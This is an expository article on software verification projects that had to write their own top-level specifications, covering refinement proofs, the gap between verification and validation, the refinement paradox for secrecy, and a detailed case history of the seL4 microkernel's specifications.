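# Verification projects that had to write their own top-level specifications

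## What a top-level specification is

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software, called the implementation, behaves as its specification requires. A specification states what a system may and must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to check claims about it. Large proofs usually include several descriptions of the system, from the very abstract down to the code, and check each one against the one above. The top-level specification is the most abstract of these, so the proof has no higher description to check it against.

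Some verification projects can take their top-level specification from a document published by an outside body. Several of the best-known projects worked on operating-system kernels, storage services and access-control engines that had no authoritative description, so they had to decide for themselves what "correct" would mean. The specifications they wrote are invented, though most drew on existing material.

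### A key-value store as an example

A key-value store keeps values under names: a client sets the key "colour" to "red", and a later request for "colour" returns "red". *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) describes IronKV, a key-value store from Microsoft Research that spreads its keys over several machines. Its top-level specification takes 34 lines and describes a single table that starts empty. A set operation changes or removes one entry and leaves the rest unchanged. A get operation returns an entry, or reports that there is none, and changes nothing. The implementation is much more complicated, because machines hand ranges of keys to one another, the network loses packets, and every machine has to track where each key is. The team proved refinement, which means that the single table allows every externally visible behaviour the machines can produce. The proof needed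 invariants, conditions that hold in every state the system can reach. The most important is that exactly one machine, or one packet in transit, claims each key. Refinement here is a safety property, a guarantee that something bad, such as a wrong answer, never happens. A store that never answered would satisfy it too, so the team also proved a liveness property, a guarantee that something good eventually happens. They proved that every message between the machines arrives if the network eventually delivers any packet that a machine keeps resending.

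Proofs of refinement usually go one step at a time. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe this method for their microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. They define a relation between states of the detailed system and states of the abstract one, for instance that a certain linked list in memory represents a certain tree. Then they show that whenever two states are related and the detailed system takes a step, the abstract system has a step after which the new states are also related. If the starting states are related too, every run of the detailed system has a matching run of the abstract one. The steps need not pair up one to one. In IronKV, moving a key between machines takes several steps in the detailed system but changes nothing in the specification's single table. Refinement also chains, so if C code refines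 a detailed design and the design refines the abstract specification, the code refines the specification.

A top-level specification can allow several outcomes for one step, which is called nondeterminism, and the code may pick any of them. The abstract specification of seL4 lets the scheduler run any thread that is ready, or the idle thread, while the level below fixes a simple scheme of priorities and turns. This keeps the top level short and lets engineers choose the details. However, the abstract specification alone does not guarantee that an urgent thread will ever run.

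Specifications vary in form and size. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists assertions inside the code, conditions on a procedure's inputs and outputs, and abstract state machines like the single table above. IronKV's specification, at 34 lines, is among the smaller ones. The abstract specification of seL4 is about 4,900 lines long because it covers details such as how programs encode the arguments of each system call.

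### How the tools work

With a proof assistant, a person writes a proof, supplying the ideas and above all the invariants, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. The resulting theorem covers every possible input and run, however many states the system has. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) uses Coq, since renamed Rocq, on variants of a kernel called CertiKOS. Isabelle can also export a finished proof for a small separate program to recheck, so people have to trust less of Isabelle itself.

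An automated verifier such as Dafny does more of the proving itself. The programmer attaches conditions to the code, and Dafny passes the resulting logical claims to Z3, a solver that searches for proofs. Hawblitzel and colleagues give the example of a procedure that halves a whole number, with the conditions that the input is above zero and the output is smaller than the input. Dafny proves this for every input without help. No general algorithm can exist for harder claims, especially those with "for all" and "there exists", so Z3 relies on heuristics and sometimes fails on correct code. The programmer then has to work out whether the code is wrong or the solver needs a hint. The result is a runnable program guaranteed to meet its conditions for all inputs, provided that Dafny and Z3 have no bug that lets a false claim through.

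A model checker checks a model of a design, not its code. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes work with one called TLC, which checks models written in TLA+, a specification language designed by Leslie Lamport. An engineer describes the starting states, the possible steps (including crashes and lost messages) and the properties that must hold, for example that all committed data is present and correct. TLC then explores every reachable state of the model. If a property fails, TLC prints the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. In the design of DynamoDB, an Amazon database, it found a way to lose data that took at least 35 steps, which human reviewers are unlikely to find. If TLC finds no failure, that result covers only the number of machines and messages the engineer chose, and programmers can still depart from the design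 in the code.

Some teams connect the specification to the production code by testing instead of proof. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai) describes this as routine at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, where specifications supply the right answers for many kinds of test. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A test tool generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing 5 under the key "a", cleaning up unused space, and deleting "a". It runs the sequence on both the real storage software and a simple reference model, and compares their contents. The clean-up does nothing in the model, so if the real clean-up loses the 5, the comparison fails. Testing finds only the bugs that appear in the sequences it runs, but it works on production code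 that would take a great deal of work to prove correct.

### Verification and validation

Verification shows whether code or a design matches its specification, but not whether the specification describes what people want. Checking that is a separate job, called validation.

Goldweber and colleagues illustrate the gap with a sorting procedure. They report that many newcomers specify only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. This specification is too weak, because a procedure that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, and Dafny will accept the proof. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If the writer instead requires the output to equal the input, order included, the specification becomes too strong, because only a list that was already in order can meet it.

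Verification can sometimes expose a specification that demands too much, but it rarely exposes one that demands too little. The overly strong condition makes it impossible to prove a correct sorting procedure, so the programmer will at least notice that something is wrong, though they may spend days looking for the mistake in the wrong place. With the weak one, the proof succeeds and nothing alerts the programmer to the mistake.

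Klein and colleagues wrote that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the kernel has the same bugs as its specification, and they agreed. But they argued that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code in the same notation and uses simpler concepts, so a person can reason about it faster, and that whole classes of bugs cannot occur in it. That is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but human readers still have to validate the specification. Goldweber and colleagues go further and argue that matching a specification to its writers' intent will always be best-effort, because the intent is not itself a formal object.

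### The trusted computing base

*Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) defined a TCB as all the access-control mechanisms of an operating system. In verification, the term has come to mean, more broadly, everything that must be right for a proof's guarantee to hold.

IronFleet's guarantee depends on the correctness of Dafny, Windows, the hardware, a short main loop, the specifications, and the compiler and runtime that turn Dafny's output into a working program. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes, says that verified systems in general run on top of unverified parts, and that a wrong assumption about one of those parts can undo the guarantee.

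With enough work, a team can remove most of these items. The Microsoft group's earlier paper, *Ironclad Apps* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2014), showed how to verify a full stack of software from the kernel and drivers up to the applications, which took the ordinary compiler and Windows off the list. Other researchers have verified a C compiler. A team can make the top-level specification easier to examine but can't remove it from the list, because a proof that checked it would need a still higher specification to check it against.

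### What the projects had to start from

A team that verifies a C compiler can start from the published ISO standard, which anyone can consult to check the team's reading, but a team that verifies a new kernel or storage service has no such text, so its own specification becomes the reference. A single proof can involve both situations. Klein and colleagues followed the C standard when they modelled the programming language, but wrote the description of the kernel themselves.

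Projects that lacked an authoritative document usually had other material to work from. The seL4 team drew on two earlier designs, the L4 family of microkernels and the EROS system. Gu and colleagues simplified an existing CertiKOS kernel. The engineers at AWS had prose designs, diagrams and published algorithms, and one of them had written detailed informal proofs for DynamoDB. For Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database, *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (2022) started from earlier models by Murat Demirbas, Ailidani Ailijiang and Dharma Shukla. It also cites Microsoft's customer documentation on consistency levels, the database's settings for how up to date a read must be.

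Access control adds another kind of starting point. Cedar is an AWS language for writing rules about who may do what. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a readable model, written in the proof assistant Lean, which the team tests against the production Rust code. AWS also had an older engine that decided whether to allow each request to its cloud, making a billion decisions per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing it with a verified engine that had to behave the same way. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) separately models how the engine's several types of policy interact.

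| Project | What existed beforehand | Who wrote the specification | What it is for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | L4 and EROS designs; a first prototype in the language Haskell | The verification team, in about four person-months | Top of a proof down to C code | Klein and colleagues |
| CertiKOS | An earlier CertiKOS kernel | The kernel's builders, mainly at Yale | Proofs for each layer of the kernel | Gu and colleagues |
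| Ironclad | Published cryptographic algorithms | The project team | Proofs about a full software stack | Hawblitzel and colleagues |
| IronFleet | Lamport's papers on Paxos, a method for getting machines to agree | The project team | Top of a proof down to running code | Hawblitzel and colleagues |
| AWS design models | Prose designs, diagrams, pseudo-code, published algorithms | AWS engineers | Model checking of designs | Newcombe and colleagues |
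| Azure Cosmos DB | Earlier models; customer documentation | Researchers, building on the earlier models | Explaining inconsistent results, including a past incident | *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* |
| ShardStore, in Amazon's S3 storage service | The running S3 service | Mostly formal-methods experts; other staff wrote 20% of the model code | Right answers for random tests | Bornholt and colleagues |
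| Cedar | In some cases, the Rust code | The Cedar team | Proofs about the model; tests of the Rust code | *How We Built Cedar* |
| New AWS authorization engine | The old engine and its policy language | Amazon staff | Proofs about the new engine | Chakarov and colleagues |
| Model of AWS authorization | Formal models of individual policies | AWS staff | Analysis of policies in combination | Barnett and colleagues |

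The earlier material constrained these writers to very different degrees. The seL4 team could take what it liked from L4 and change the rest. Chakarov and colleagues had almost no freedom, because customers already depended on the old engine's answers, including any that nobody would choose today. Cedar falls in between. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) reports that the team sometimes treated the Rust code as the specification and checked the model against it before attempting any proofs about the model.

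## What a proof can show about its own specification

A refinement proof compares two sets of behaviours. Members of the seL4 team give the definition in one line in Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*. Take an abstract system A, a concrete system C, a starting state s and a sequence of steps t. Let execution(A, s, t) be the set of observable states that A can reach from s by taking those steps. Then C refines A if, for every s and every t:

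execution(C, s, t) ⊆ execution(A, s, t)

The formula means that the code can end up only in states that the specification allows. The code may do less than the specification allows, and the formula does not limit what the specification can allow.

### Forward simulation

The step-by-step method from the seL4 proof is called forward simulation. It needs a relation R between concrete and abstract states that holds only between states that look the same from outside, and a proof of two facts:

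- Every starting state of C has a starting state of A for which R holds.
- Whenever R holds between s and a, and C can step from s to s′, A can step from a to some a′ such that R holds between s′ and a′.

The inclusion follows by induction on the number of steps. Klein and colleagues applied the method to the actions of user programs as well as to the kernel's own steps. They modelled user programs as able to make arbitrary changes to any memory they can reach, so the theorem also covers buggy and malicious programs.

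Forward simulation sometimes fails even though the inclusion is true. Suppose a raffle's specification decides whether a ticket wins at the time of purchase, while the code decides when the buyer scratches the ticket. Buyers see the same results either way. But after the purchase, the code's undecided ticket has to match one that is already a winner or a loser in the specification, and the code can still produce the opposite result. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations. I*, describe backward simulation, which matches steps from the later state to the earlier one and handles cases like this. So a proof attempt may fail because of the method, even when nothing is wrong with the code or the specification.

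### Which properties carry down to the code

If no run of the specification does some harmful thing, and every run of the code is also a run of the specification, then no run of the code does it either. This argument works for any property that one can check on a single run. Klein and colleagues put it in terms of Hoare logic, whose statements have the form "if this condition holds before the operation, that one holds after it". In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues used it to bound what a program running on seL4 can write to, and their result holds for the C code by refinement. Murray and colleagues estimated that working on the abstract specification reduced the labour of their own security proof by about a factor of ten.

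An implementation also inherits liveness from its specification, provided that the proof compares whole runs, including infinite ones, and that the specification rules out runs that stall. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) handles liveness by giving each specification two parts, a state machine for safety and a separate liveness property. IronKV's specification, a single table, has only the state machine.

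A property can't be transferred from the specification to the code if the specification can't express it. The seL4 model leaves out the fine-grained timing of the hardware, so the proofs don't rule out leaks of secrets through timing.

### Too weak, contradictory or too strong

The earlier sorting example can be restated as an inclusion. For the list 3, 1, 2, the specification that requires only ordered output allows 1, 2, 3, but also 5, 5, 5 and the empty list, so a program that always returns the empty list stays inside the allowed set. The full specification allows only 1, 2, 3.

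The computer scientist W. D. Maurer wrote in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters to a computing journal, that he expected verified programs to have bugs such as sending out a check for $0.00, because nobody had specified that they shouldn't. Auditors later found a similar omission in IronFleet's specification, concerning duplicate requests.

A specification that requires the output list to be both ordered and identical to the input contradicts itself, because no list meets both conditions when the input is 3, 1, 2. If the proof method requires the program to finish, no program can pass, and the writer learns that something is wrong. But a method that checks only the answers of runs that finish will pass a program that loops forever, since it never gives a wrong answer. The seL4 team ruled out that possibility by proving that every system call finishes and returns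 to the user's program.

A contradiction among a specification's assumptions is dangerous because every program then satisfies the specification. For example, a specification might promise sorted output only for lists that have at least one element and also have length zero. No such lists exist, so even a program that finishes and returns nonsense meets the specification. A simple precaution is to produce one input that meets all the assumptions.

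A specification can also be consistent and still require more than the code can do. While verifying the C code, the seL4 team made 34 changes to their specifications to reflect limits of the implementation, such as the maximum size of the identifiers for address spaces. The proof exposed these mismatches, but people had to decide whether the code or the specification was wrong.

### The refinement paradox

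Refinement often fails to preserve secrecy. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) gives a small example, a program with a hidden variable h and a visible variable v. Suppose each can be 0 or 1. The specification lets the program set v to either value, so an observer who knows only the specification learns nothing about h from v. The implementation sets v equal to h. The specification allows the resulting value of v whether h is 0 or 1, so the implementation is a correct refinement, but anyone who knows the code can learn h by looking at v.

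A single run is not enough to judge secrecy. Seeing v = 0 leaves h secret only if another run, with h = 1, could also have produced v = 0, and refinement may remove any run, including that one. Mantel (2001) states the general result that most standard forms of refinement preserve safety and liveness but do not, in general, preserve information-flow properties.

Morgan's repair adds a third variable, the shadow H, which holds every value that h could still have as far as the observer can tell. A refinement may enlarge H but may not shrink it. After the specification's free choice, H is {0, 1}. After the program sets v to h, H contains only the actual value, so the stricter rule rejects the implementation. The repair fits with the ordinary rules for rearranging programs only if one assumes a stronger observer, who remembers every earlier value of v and sees which branch the program took. Setting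 v to h then counts as a leak even if the program immediately overwrites v with 0. As recently as 2024, Kammüller's *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* took up Morgan's solution for a security framework in Isabelle.

The 2009 proof of seL4 was correct, but its abstract specification did not require the kernel to isolate programs from one another. The specification let the scheduler run any ready thread, so a scheduler that chose according to a secret would have been a correct refinement. *Verified information flow security*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that the confidentiality proof needed a largely deterministic specification. Writing a separate one by hand would have duplicated about 98% of the original, so the team made the original extensible instead. The kernel's existing scheduler, which had not been designed for isolation, did leak information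 through its decisions, and the team modified it to follow a fixed schedule. They also chose a definition of secrecy that refinement preserves.

### Can proof reach what people want?

The best-known attack on program verification is De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Three of its arguments bear on specifications. First, requirements are informal and programs are formal, and "the transition itself must necessarily be informal". Second, showing that a program matches its specification has value only if people derived the two independently, but in practice they revise each in light of the other. Third, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read it, reuse it and find its mistakes, but nobody will do that for a long, dull verification.

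Maurer accepted the first argument, agreeing that proof can settle verification but not validation, and added that in practice errors in the specification usually outnumber errors in the program. Leslie Lamport, who also wrote a letter, later commented in a note on *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions, partly because it argued against verification's most naive proponents.

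The seL4 record supports the premise of the second argument. The first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification, about half related to bugs in the algorithms or design and the rest made for convenience in the proof. So the specification was not an independent standard for judging the code. But the argument's "only if" is too strong, because the later proof about the C code still uncovered 144 defects. The revisions do weaken the inference that if the code and specification agree, both are what people want.

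As for the third argument, De Millo and colleagues predicted that nobody would ever verify a system large enough for real work, and seL4 proved them wrong. A program checks its 200,000 lines of proof script, so no one has to read them all. Only the specification still needs human readers, and De Millo and colleagues doubted that real specifications would be readable. They cited the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Joshua Turner, in the same set of letters, argued that a formal specification is itself a program, about as long as the one it specifies and with the same kinds of errors. IronKV's very short specification is good evidence against Turner's claim, while seL4's much longer one is weaker evidence.

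In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a specification can fail to match the world, not only what people want. His opening example is a false alarm in 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. A program and its specification both rest on someone's model of the world, and a proof connects the program only to that model. One reply is that formal work makes the model's assumptions explicit. Murray and colleagues argue that evaluators of seL4 can now concentrate on checking those assumptions, which is much simpler than establishing security from scratch. This helps with assumptions that someone has written down, but it would not have helped at Thule, where the designers had not thought of the moon.

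James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) raises a different objection, that an algorithm is a mathematical object but a running program is a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Klein and colleagues concede this when they write that verification always rests on assumptions. Maurer had already compared program proofs to calculations in bridge engineering, which are approximate but still raise confidence. De Millo and colleagues answered that there was no objective evidence that verification raised confidence as well as ordinary testing did. Fetzer's point is correct, but it concerns the machine that runs the code and applies equally to a project with a published standard, so it is less specific to invented specifications than Smith's.

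### Ways to justify a specification

Richard Hill, also writing in 1979, held that neither testing nor proof can detect an error in the specification, because the program meets it. This is true of the proof that links code to specification. Other kinds of work can find such errors, though each misses some of them.

Reading a specification is the most direct way to check it. A careful reader can catch a wrong rule or a condition that plainly contradicts another, and this is easier when the specification is short. Readers are worse at noticing missing requirements. For example, a sorting specification that requires only ordered output contains no false statement, so a reader may not notice that it doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

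Proving expected consequences of a specification is a better way to find omissions. If a specification of sorting requires only that the output be in order, nobody can prove from it that the output has the same length as the input, because the empty list is also in order. Sewell and colleagues' result about write access is a check of this kind on a full kernel. The method depends on someone thinking of the consequence to prove, and it gives false assurance when the specification is contradictory, because every consequence then follows.

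Later proofs that rely on a specification can reveal what it leaves out. Suppose a program sorts a list of customers and then looks one up. Its proof needs the customer to still be in the list after sorting, and fails if the sort's specification doesn't guarantee that. This exposes the missing condition even if nobody was looking for it. CertiKOS takes this furthest, with specifications meant to support any proof about the code that uses them. In seL4, the secrecy proof identified features that the kernel's users must not share between isolated partitions. For example, deleting a capability, a token that grants access, could in some cases have effects visible across the boundary. Later proofs don't reveal faults in parts of the specification they don't use. A specification that promises too much makes later proofs easier, so only the proof that the code meets the specification can expose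 that fault.

A team can also test an executable specification by comparing it with a real system or running real programs on it. The seL4 team connected their Haskell prototype to a hardware simulator and ran part of Iguana, an embedded operating system, on top of it. Such tests can reveal missing cases, overly strict rules and misunderstandings of what users' programs do. They cover only the inputs that someone tries, and a comparison with an older system will miss any mistake the specification copied from it. If the specification allows more than one result, the comparison takes extra work because a difference in output may be legitimate.

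Outside review brings in people who do not share the specification writers' assumptions. It is the only one of these methods that directly addresses the worry about independence, and it might catch an omission like the moon at Thule. How much it catches depends on how much time the reviewers have, how well they know the system's field of use, and how well they can read the formal language.

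## seL4: an abstract specification written beside a prototype

The builders of seL4 kept unusually detailed records of how they made their specification. They worked at NICTA, an Australian research centre, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). A group of kernel developers designed seL4, and a group of verification specialists wrote the proofs. Nearly all the evidence about the specification's origins, including the counts of bugs, changes and months of work, comes from their own papers.

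### A prototype that both groups could read

*Towards a Practical, Verified Kernel* (Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues, 2007) describes a conflict between the ways kernel developers and verification specialists work. Kernel developers usually work upwards from the hardware, and they will change what a kernel offers its users if that makes it faster. Verification specialists work downwards from a simple mathematical model. Whether a piece of data takes four bytes or five makes little difference in such a model, but the extra byte can slow down an important operation in a real kernel. An English specification would have been easy for both groups to read, but ambiguous. If the developers had started in C, the verification specialists would have had to extract a clean model from low-level code that might contain bugs.

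The compromise was a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a language whose programs consist mostly of mathematical functions, which makes them comparatively easy to translate into logic. Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone write in *Experience Report* (2009) that one reason for choosing Haskell over similar languages was that UNSW taught it to beginners, so experienced Haskell programmers were close at hand. Developers with little Haskell experience were comfortable with it in less than a month. The team also thought it important that people with an operating-systems background did the design. The verifiers believed that if they had designed the kernel themselves, they would have produced "a much more elegant, but much more useless microkernel".

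A kernel responds to events, such as a program's request for a service or a signal from a device. The team connected the Haskell prototype to a simulated processor, which ran ordinary compiled programs until one needed the kernel. The simulator then passed the event to the prototype, which computed the result and updated the program's registers and memory as a real kernel would. Early versions used short test sequences instead of programs, and later ones used simulators of Alpha and ARM processors.

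The Haskell prototype let the designers learn from real software before the kernel existed on real hardware. When they tried to build a larger system on it, they found that an operation for swapping items in a single step would make the work much simpler, and they added it within hours. The Haskell source also contained the text of the reference manual, which kept the manual consistent with the running program. The team's slogan was "we run the manual", and *Running the manual* (Derrin, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2006) had already set out the method. However, the developers found it hard to keep implementation details from cluttering the manual.

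The team first translated the Haskell into Isabelle/HOL by hand and later wrote a program to do it. The developers had to stay within a subset of Haskell that could be translated. For example, they could not rely on laziness, which delays a calculation until its result is needed. Isabelle also requires a proof that every function finishes. While writing these proofs, the verifiers found an obscure case in which sending a message could take unlimited time.

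The translation became the executable specification, the middle of the three levels in the proof. A faulty translator would not invalidate the final theorem, because the theorem connects the abstract specification to the C code and does not involve the Haskell source.

The developers could not ship the Haskell version because Haskell needs a runtime much bigger than the kernel, and the runtime's garbage collection does not suit real-time systems. They wrote the C code by hand, following the executable specification closely, and the first version took three weeks.

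### A separate specification, written by hand

Once the design of the Haskell prototype had begun to settle, the verification team wrote the abstract specification directly in Isabelle. It describes what each kernel operation does, while the executable specification describes how. Work on both the abstract specification and the C code led to further changes in the prototype, which remained the project's central reference.

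Klein and colleagues give these figures for 2009:

| Part | How the team made it | Lines | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | By hand in Isabelle | 4,900 | About 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | By hand | 5,700 | About 2 person-years |
| Executable specification | Automatic translation | 13,000 | 3 person-months to set up the translator |
| C kernel | By hand | 8,700 | About 2 person-months |
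| Proofs, including libraries | By hand, with some generated parts | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |

The abstract specification therefore took less than 2% as much labour as the proofs, though 9 of the proofs' 20 person-years went into languages, tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about 6 person-years. They thought this compared well with the price of a high-level evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products.

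The abstract specification fixes the encoding of every request and the error that each bad request produces, so any kernel that refines it can run the same compiled programs. Cock, Klein and Sewell note in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement* (2008) that this part looks very similar in the abstract and executable specifications.

The two specifications differ much more in how they represent the kernel's internal data. For example, the kernel has to track which capabilities, or access tokens, came from which others. The abstract specification represents this record as a function that takes each capability to its parent. The executable specification stores the same tree as linked lists, with extra information about depth, because the C code does.

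The abstract specification borrowed its structure from the prototype. This made the proof easier, but the *Experience Report* concedes that it probably also made the specification more concrete. Borrowing the structure also made it easy for the verifiers to copy any misunderstanding the designers had when they wrote the Haskell. Running real programs on the prototype gave some protection against this.

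### The scheduler at three levels

The scheduler decides which thread runs next. Suppose three threads are ready to run, A with priority 200 and B and C each with priority 100.

The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any ready thread or the idle thread, which does nothing. If threads A, B and C are ready, there are four permitted results. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the specification, although no program would ever run.

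The executable specification has a queue of threads for each priority. It searches the queues from the highest priority down, removing threads that cannot run, until it finds one that can. If it finds none, it picks the idle thread. In the example it must pick A. If A stopped, B and C would take turns. To prove refinement, the team had to show that the search always ends in one of the four results the abstract level permits. The queues also duplicate information that the kernel already keeps about each thread, so the team had to prove that the two copies always agree.

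In C, the queues are linked lists, in which each thread's record points to its neighbours. Klein and colleagues print the code that changes a thread's priority. If thread B is waiting in the queue for priority 100 and its priority rises to 150, the code unlinks B from the old list, links it into the list for 150 and records the new priority. If B can no longer run, the code leaves it out of the new list and clears the marker that shows it is in a queue. The abstract specification has no queues, so nothing in it corresponds to this relinking. The second proof had to show that the pointers in memory always represent the lists in the executable specification.

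The C code refines the executable specification, so the team had proved that it schedules by priority. But the specification that guarantees this is 13,000 lines of mostly generated text.

### How the specification moved during the proofs

The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. The main 2009 paper says about half of these changes related to bugs, while the *Experience Report*, from the same year, puts genuine bugs and design defects at less than half. Some of the other changes only rearranged functions so that the two specifications matched.

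The abstract specification needed more correction than the Haskell prototype, although it was much shorter. The gap was even wider in an interim count by Elphinstone and colleagues, with 109 changes to the abstract specification and 37 to the Haskell. Cock and colleagues explain that the abstract specification contained far more typos and copying errors because Isabelle had type-checked it but nobody could run it.

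They also found about ten conceptual problems that would have led to crashes or security holes. One bug from this stage was in the operation that moves a capability. The designers had believed it was as safe as the copy operation, which took the same arguments, but moving a capability violated security in some cases where copying did not. Another bug made a delete function misbehave when objects pointed to one another in a circle.

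Many of these errors surfaced in conversations between the verifiers and the developers. To complete the proof, the verifiers had to know which conditions always held inside the kernel. The developers usually knew and could explain why, but sometimes the explanation was wrong. The *Experience Report* warns verifiers to be careful when a developer says the kernel never does something, because confirming it usually means proving a new fact about the whole kernel. The proof therefore helped with validation partly by making two groups with different backgrounds explain the system to each other.

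Before the second proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for Intel x86 processors had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof then uncovered 144 more, most of which were typos, misreadings of the executable specification, or places that programmers had forgotten to update. For instance, the ARM interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one line of code tested for zero. None of the 144 came from a flawed algorithm, because the first proof had already dealt with those.

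The C proof led to 44 specification changes that made the proof easier, in addition to the 34 that exposed limits of the implementation to users. The *Experience Report* adds that the team changed the observable behaviour in both specifications for some optimisations. One such change was to the order in which the kernel checks a request's arguments, which determines the error a program receives if its request contains two mistakes.

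Reordering the checks might have violated a published standard, but seL4 had none to implement, so the team could choose the faster order and edit the specification. This change seems harmless, but a harmful one could also have passed the proof, because the final theorem compares only the final versions of the specification and the code. The published counts do not separate changes that users could notice from internal rearrangement, so it is unclear how often the team changed the specification to suit the code. Most of the changes the team describes look like improvements, such as correcting typos, adding missing checks and stating previously hidden limits.

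Together, the prototype and the proof also give good evidence that the abstract specification is not too strict for the real programs the prototype ran. The abstract specification allows everything the executable one does, so it cannot forbid the behaviour those programs depended on. However, this gives no evidence that the abstract specification demands enough.

### The answer to the cynic

The team answers the cynic's objection that the code now has exactly the specification's bugs partly by pointing to the specification's size. They say the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code "in the same notation", comparing its 4,900 lines with the 15,000 lines the C code takes up once translated into Isabelle. The specification is more than half as long as the C source itself. A reader still has a lot to check, and the early error counts show that a shorter, more abstract text can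 contain more simple mistakes than a longer one that somebody has run.

The stronger part of the reply is that, if its assumptions hold, the proof also shows that the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop, never follows a null pointer, and can't be subverted by a malformed request from a program. Nearly everyone wants these properties, and people can understand them without reading 4,900 lines of Isabelle. The cynic is therefore wrong about a large and dangerous class of bugs, but right that rules can be precise and consistent without being what users want. To address that problem, Klein and colleagues suggested adding even more abstract models, each devoted to one property.

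### Integrity

Sewell and colleagues describe a system by a policy, a diagram with a label for each component and arrows for its authority over others, such as permission to read, write or send messages. Their integrity theorem, which covers write access, states that when a component calls the kernel, the call changes the system only in ways the policy allows for that component. A companion theorem states that a component cannot gain authority beyond the policy.

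The example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two classified networks. Its router runs Linux, which has millions of lines of unverified code. The device gives each instance of the router access to only one of the two networks. The theorems establish limits on what the router can alter, and nobody has to verify Linux to know that those limits hold.

The proof took four months and about 10 person-months, and the team did not have to change the specification or the code. That is encouraging, because people can judge an integrity policy much more easily than the full specification. But an earlier proof had already exposed a few access-control violations in the specification. They involved rights that made little sense, such as read-only access to a thread, and the team removed those rights.

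The integrity theorem also has conditions. For example, seL4 had a shortcut for calling a service in another component, but it gave the caller so much authority over that component that the policy had to treat the two as one. The developers already knew about this problem, and the theorem made it explicit that mutually distrusting components could not use the shortcut.

### Removing choices to protect secrets

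Secrecy required much more work on the specification. The abstract specification was short partly because it left some choices open, but because of the refinement paradox, those open choices allowed implementations that leak information. Matichuk and Murray, in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs* (2012), found these open choices in three main places: the scheduler, the order in which the kernel hands out hardware address-space identifiers, and the order in which it deletes capabilities when a program revokes a whole family of them.

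They illustrate their solution with a function that returns an unused number. Suppose 3, 5 and 8 are free. The original specification lets the function return any of them. The extensible version first gets a set of candidates from a placeholder. If that set is empty or contains a number that is not free, the specification uses all the free numbers instead. A placeholder that always supplies every free number gives back the original specification, while one that supplies only the first number on a list, say 5, leaves no choice. Because the candidates are checked, anything the team had proved about the original, such as that the function never returns a number already in use, holds for every version. Applying the technique to seL4 changed about 2% of the abstract specification and about 1,000 of 65,000 lines of existing proof, but the new scheduler had not yet been added.

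The finished scheduler runs partitions, the groups of threads that must stay isolated, on a fixed schedule and uses priorities only within each partition. Suppose thread A is in one partition, and threads B and C are in another. During the second partition's turn, the kernel runs B or C, and A must wait for the turn to end even if it is ready and more urgent. In return, the choice of partition can no longer reveal anything about what the threads are doing.

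Murray and colleagues report that the information-flow project took about 51 person-months: 26 for the security proofs, 2 for the scheduler, and 23 for making the abstract specification more deterministic. This last task took almost six times as much effort as writing the specification had, though much of that effort probably went into repairing older proofs. It also exposed several cases in which programs could observe kernel decisions that depended on internal details absent from the abstract specification.

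The team dealt with other leaks by restricting how people use the kernel. seL4 destroys an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a partition that deletes its own capability might learn whether another partition still has one. The theorem requires whoever configures the system to keep a spare copy of each such capability where no partition can reach it. It also requires that no partition receive device interrupts, so drivers must poll their devices. These rules are reasonable, but they put part of the security requirement outside the kernel's specification, in conditions that people have to follow.

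Matichuk and Murray point out that because the original specification did not fix a scheduler, the integrity proof holds for every sensible one, and later changes to scheduling cannot break it. The same description was too loose for secrecy, so the team had to know which property they wanted before they could judge whether the description was suitable.

### Maintenance and review

Later work added a proof that the compiled binary matches the C code, and a tool that sets up user-level systems in line with the access-control proof (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014). The project's current summary, *Verification*, still lists assembly code, start-up code and hardware among the proofs' assumptions.

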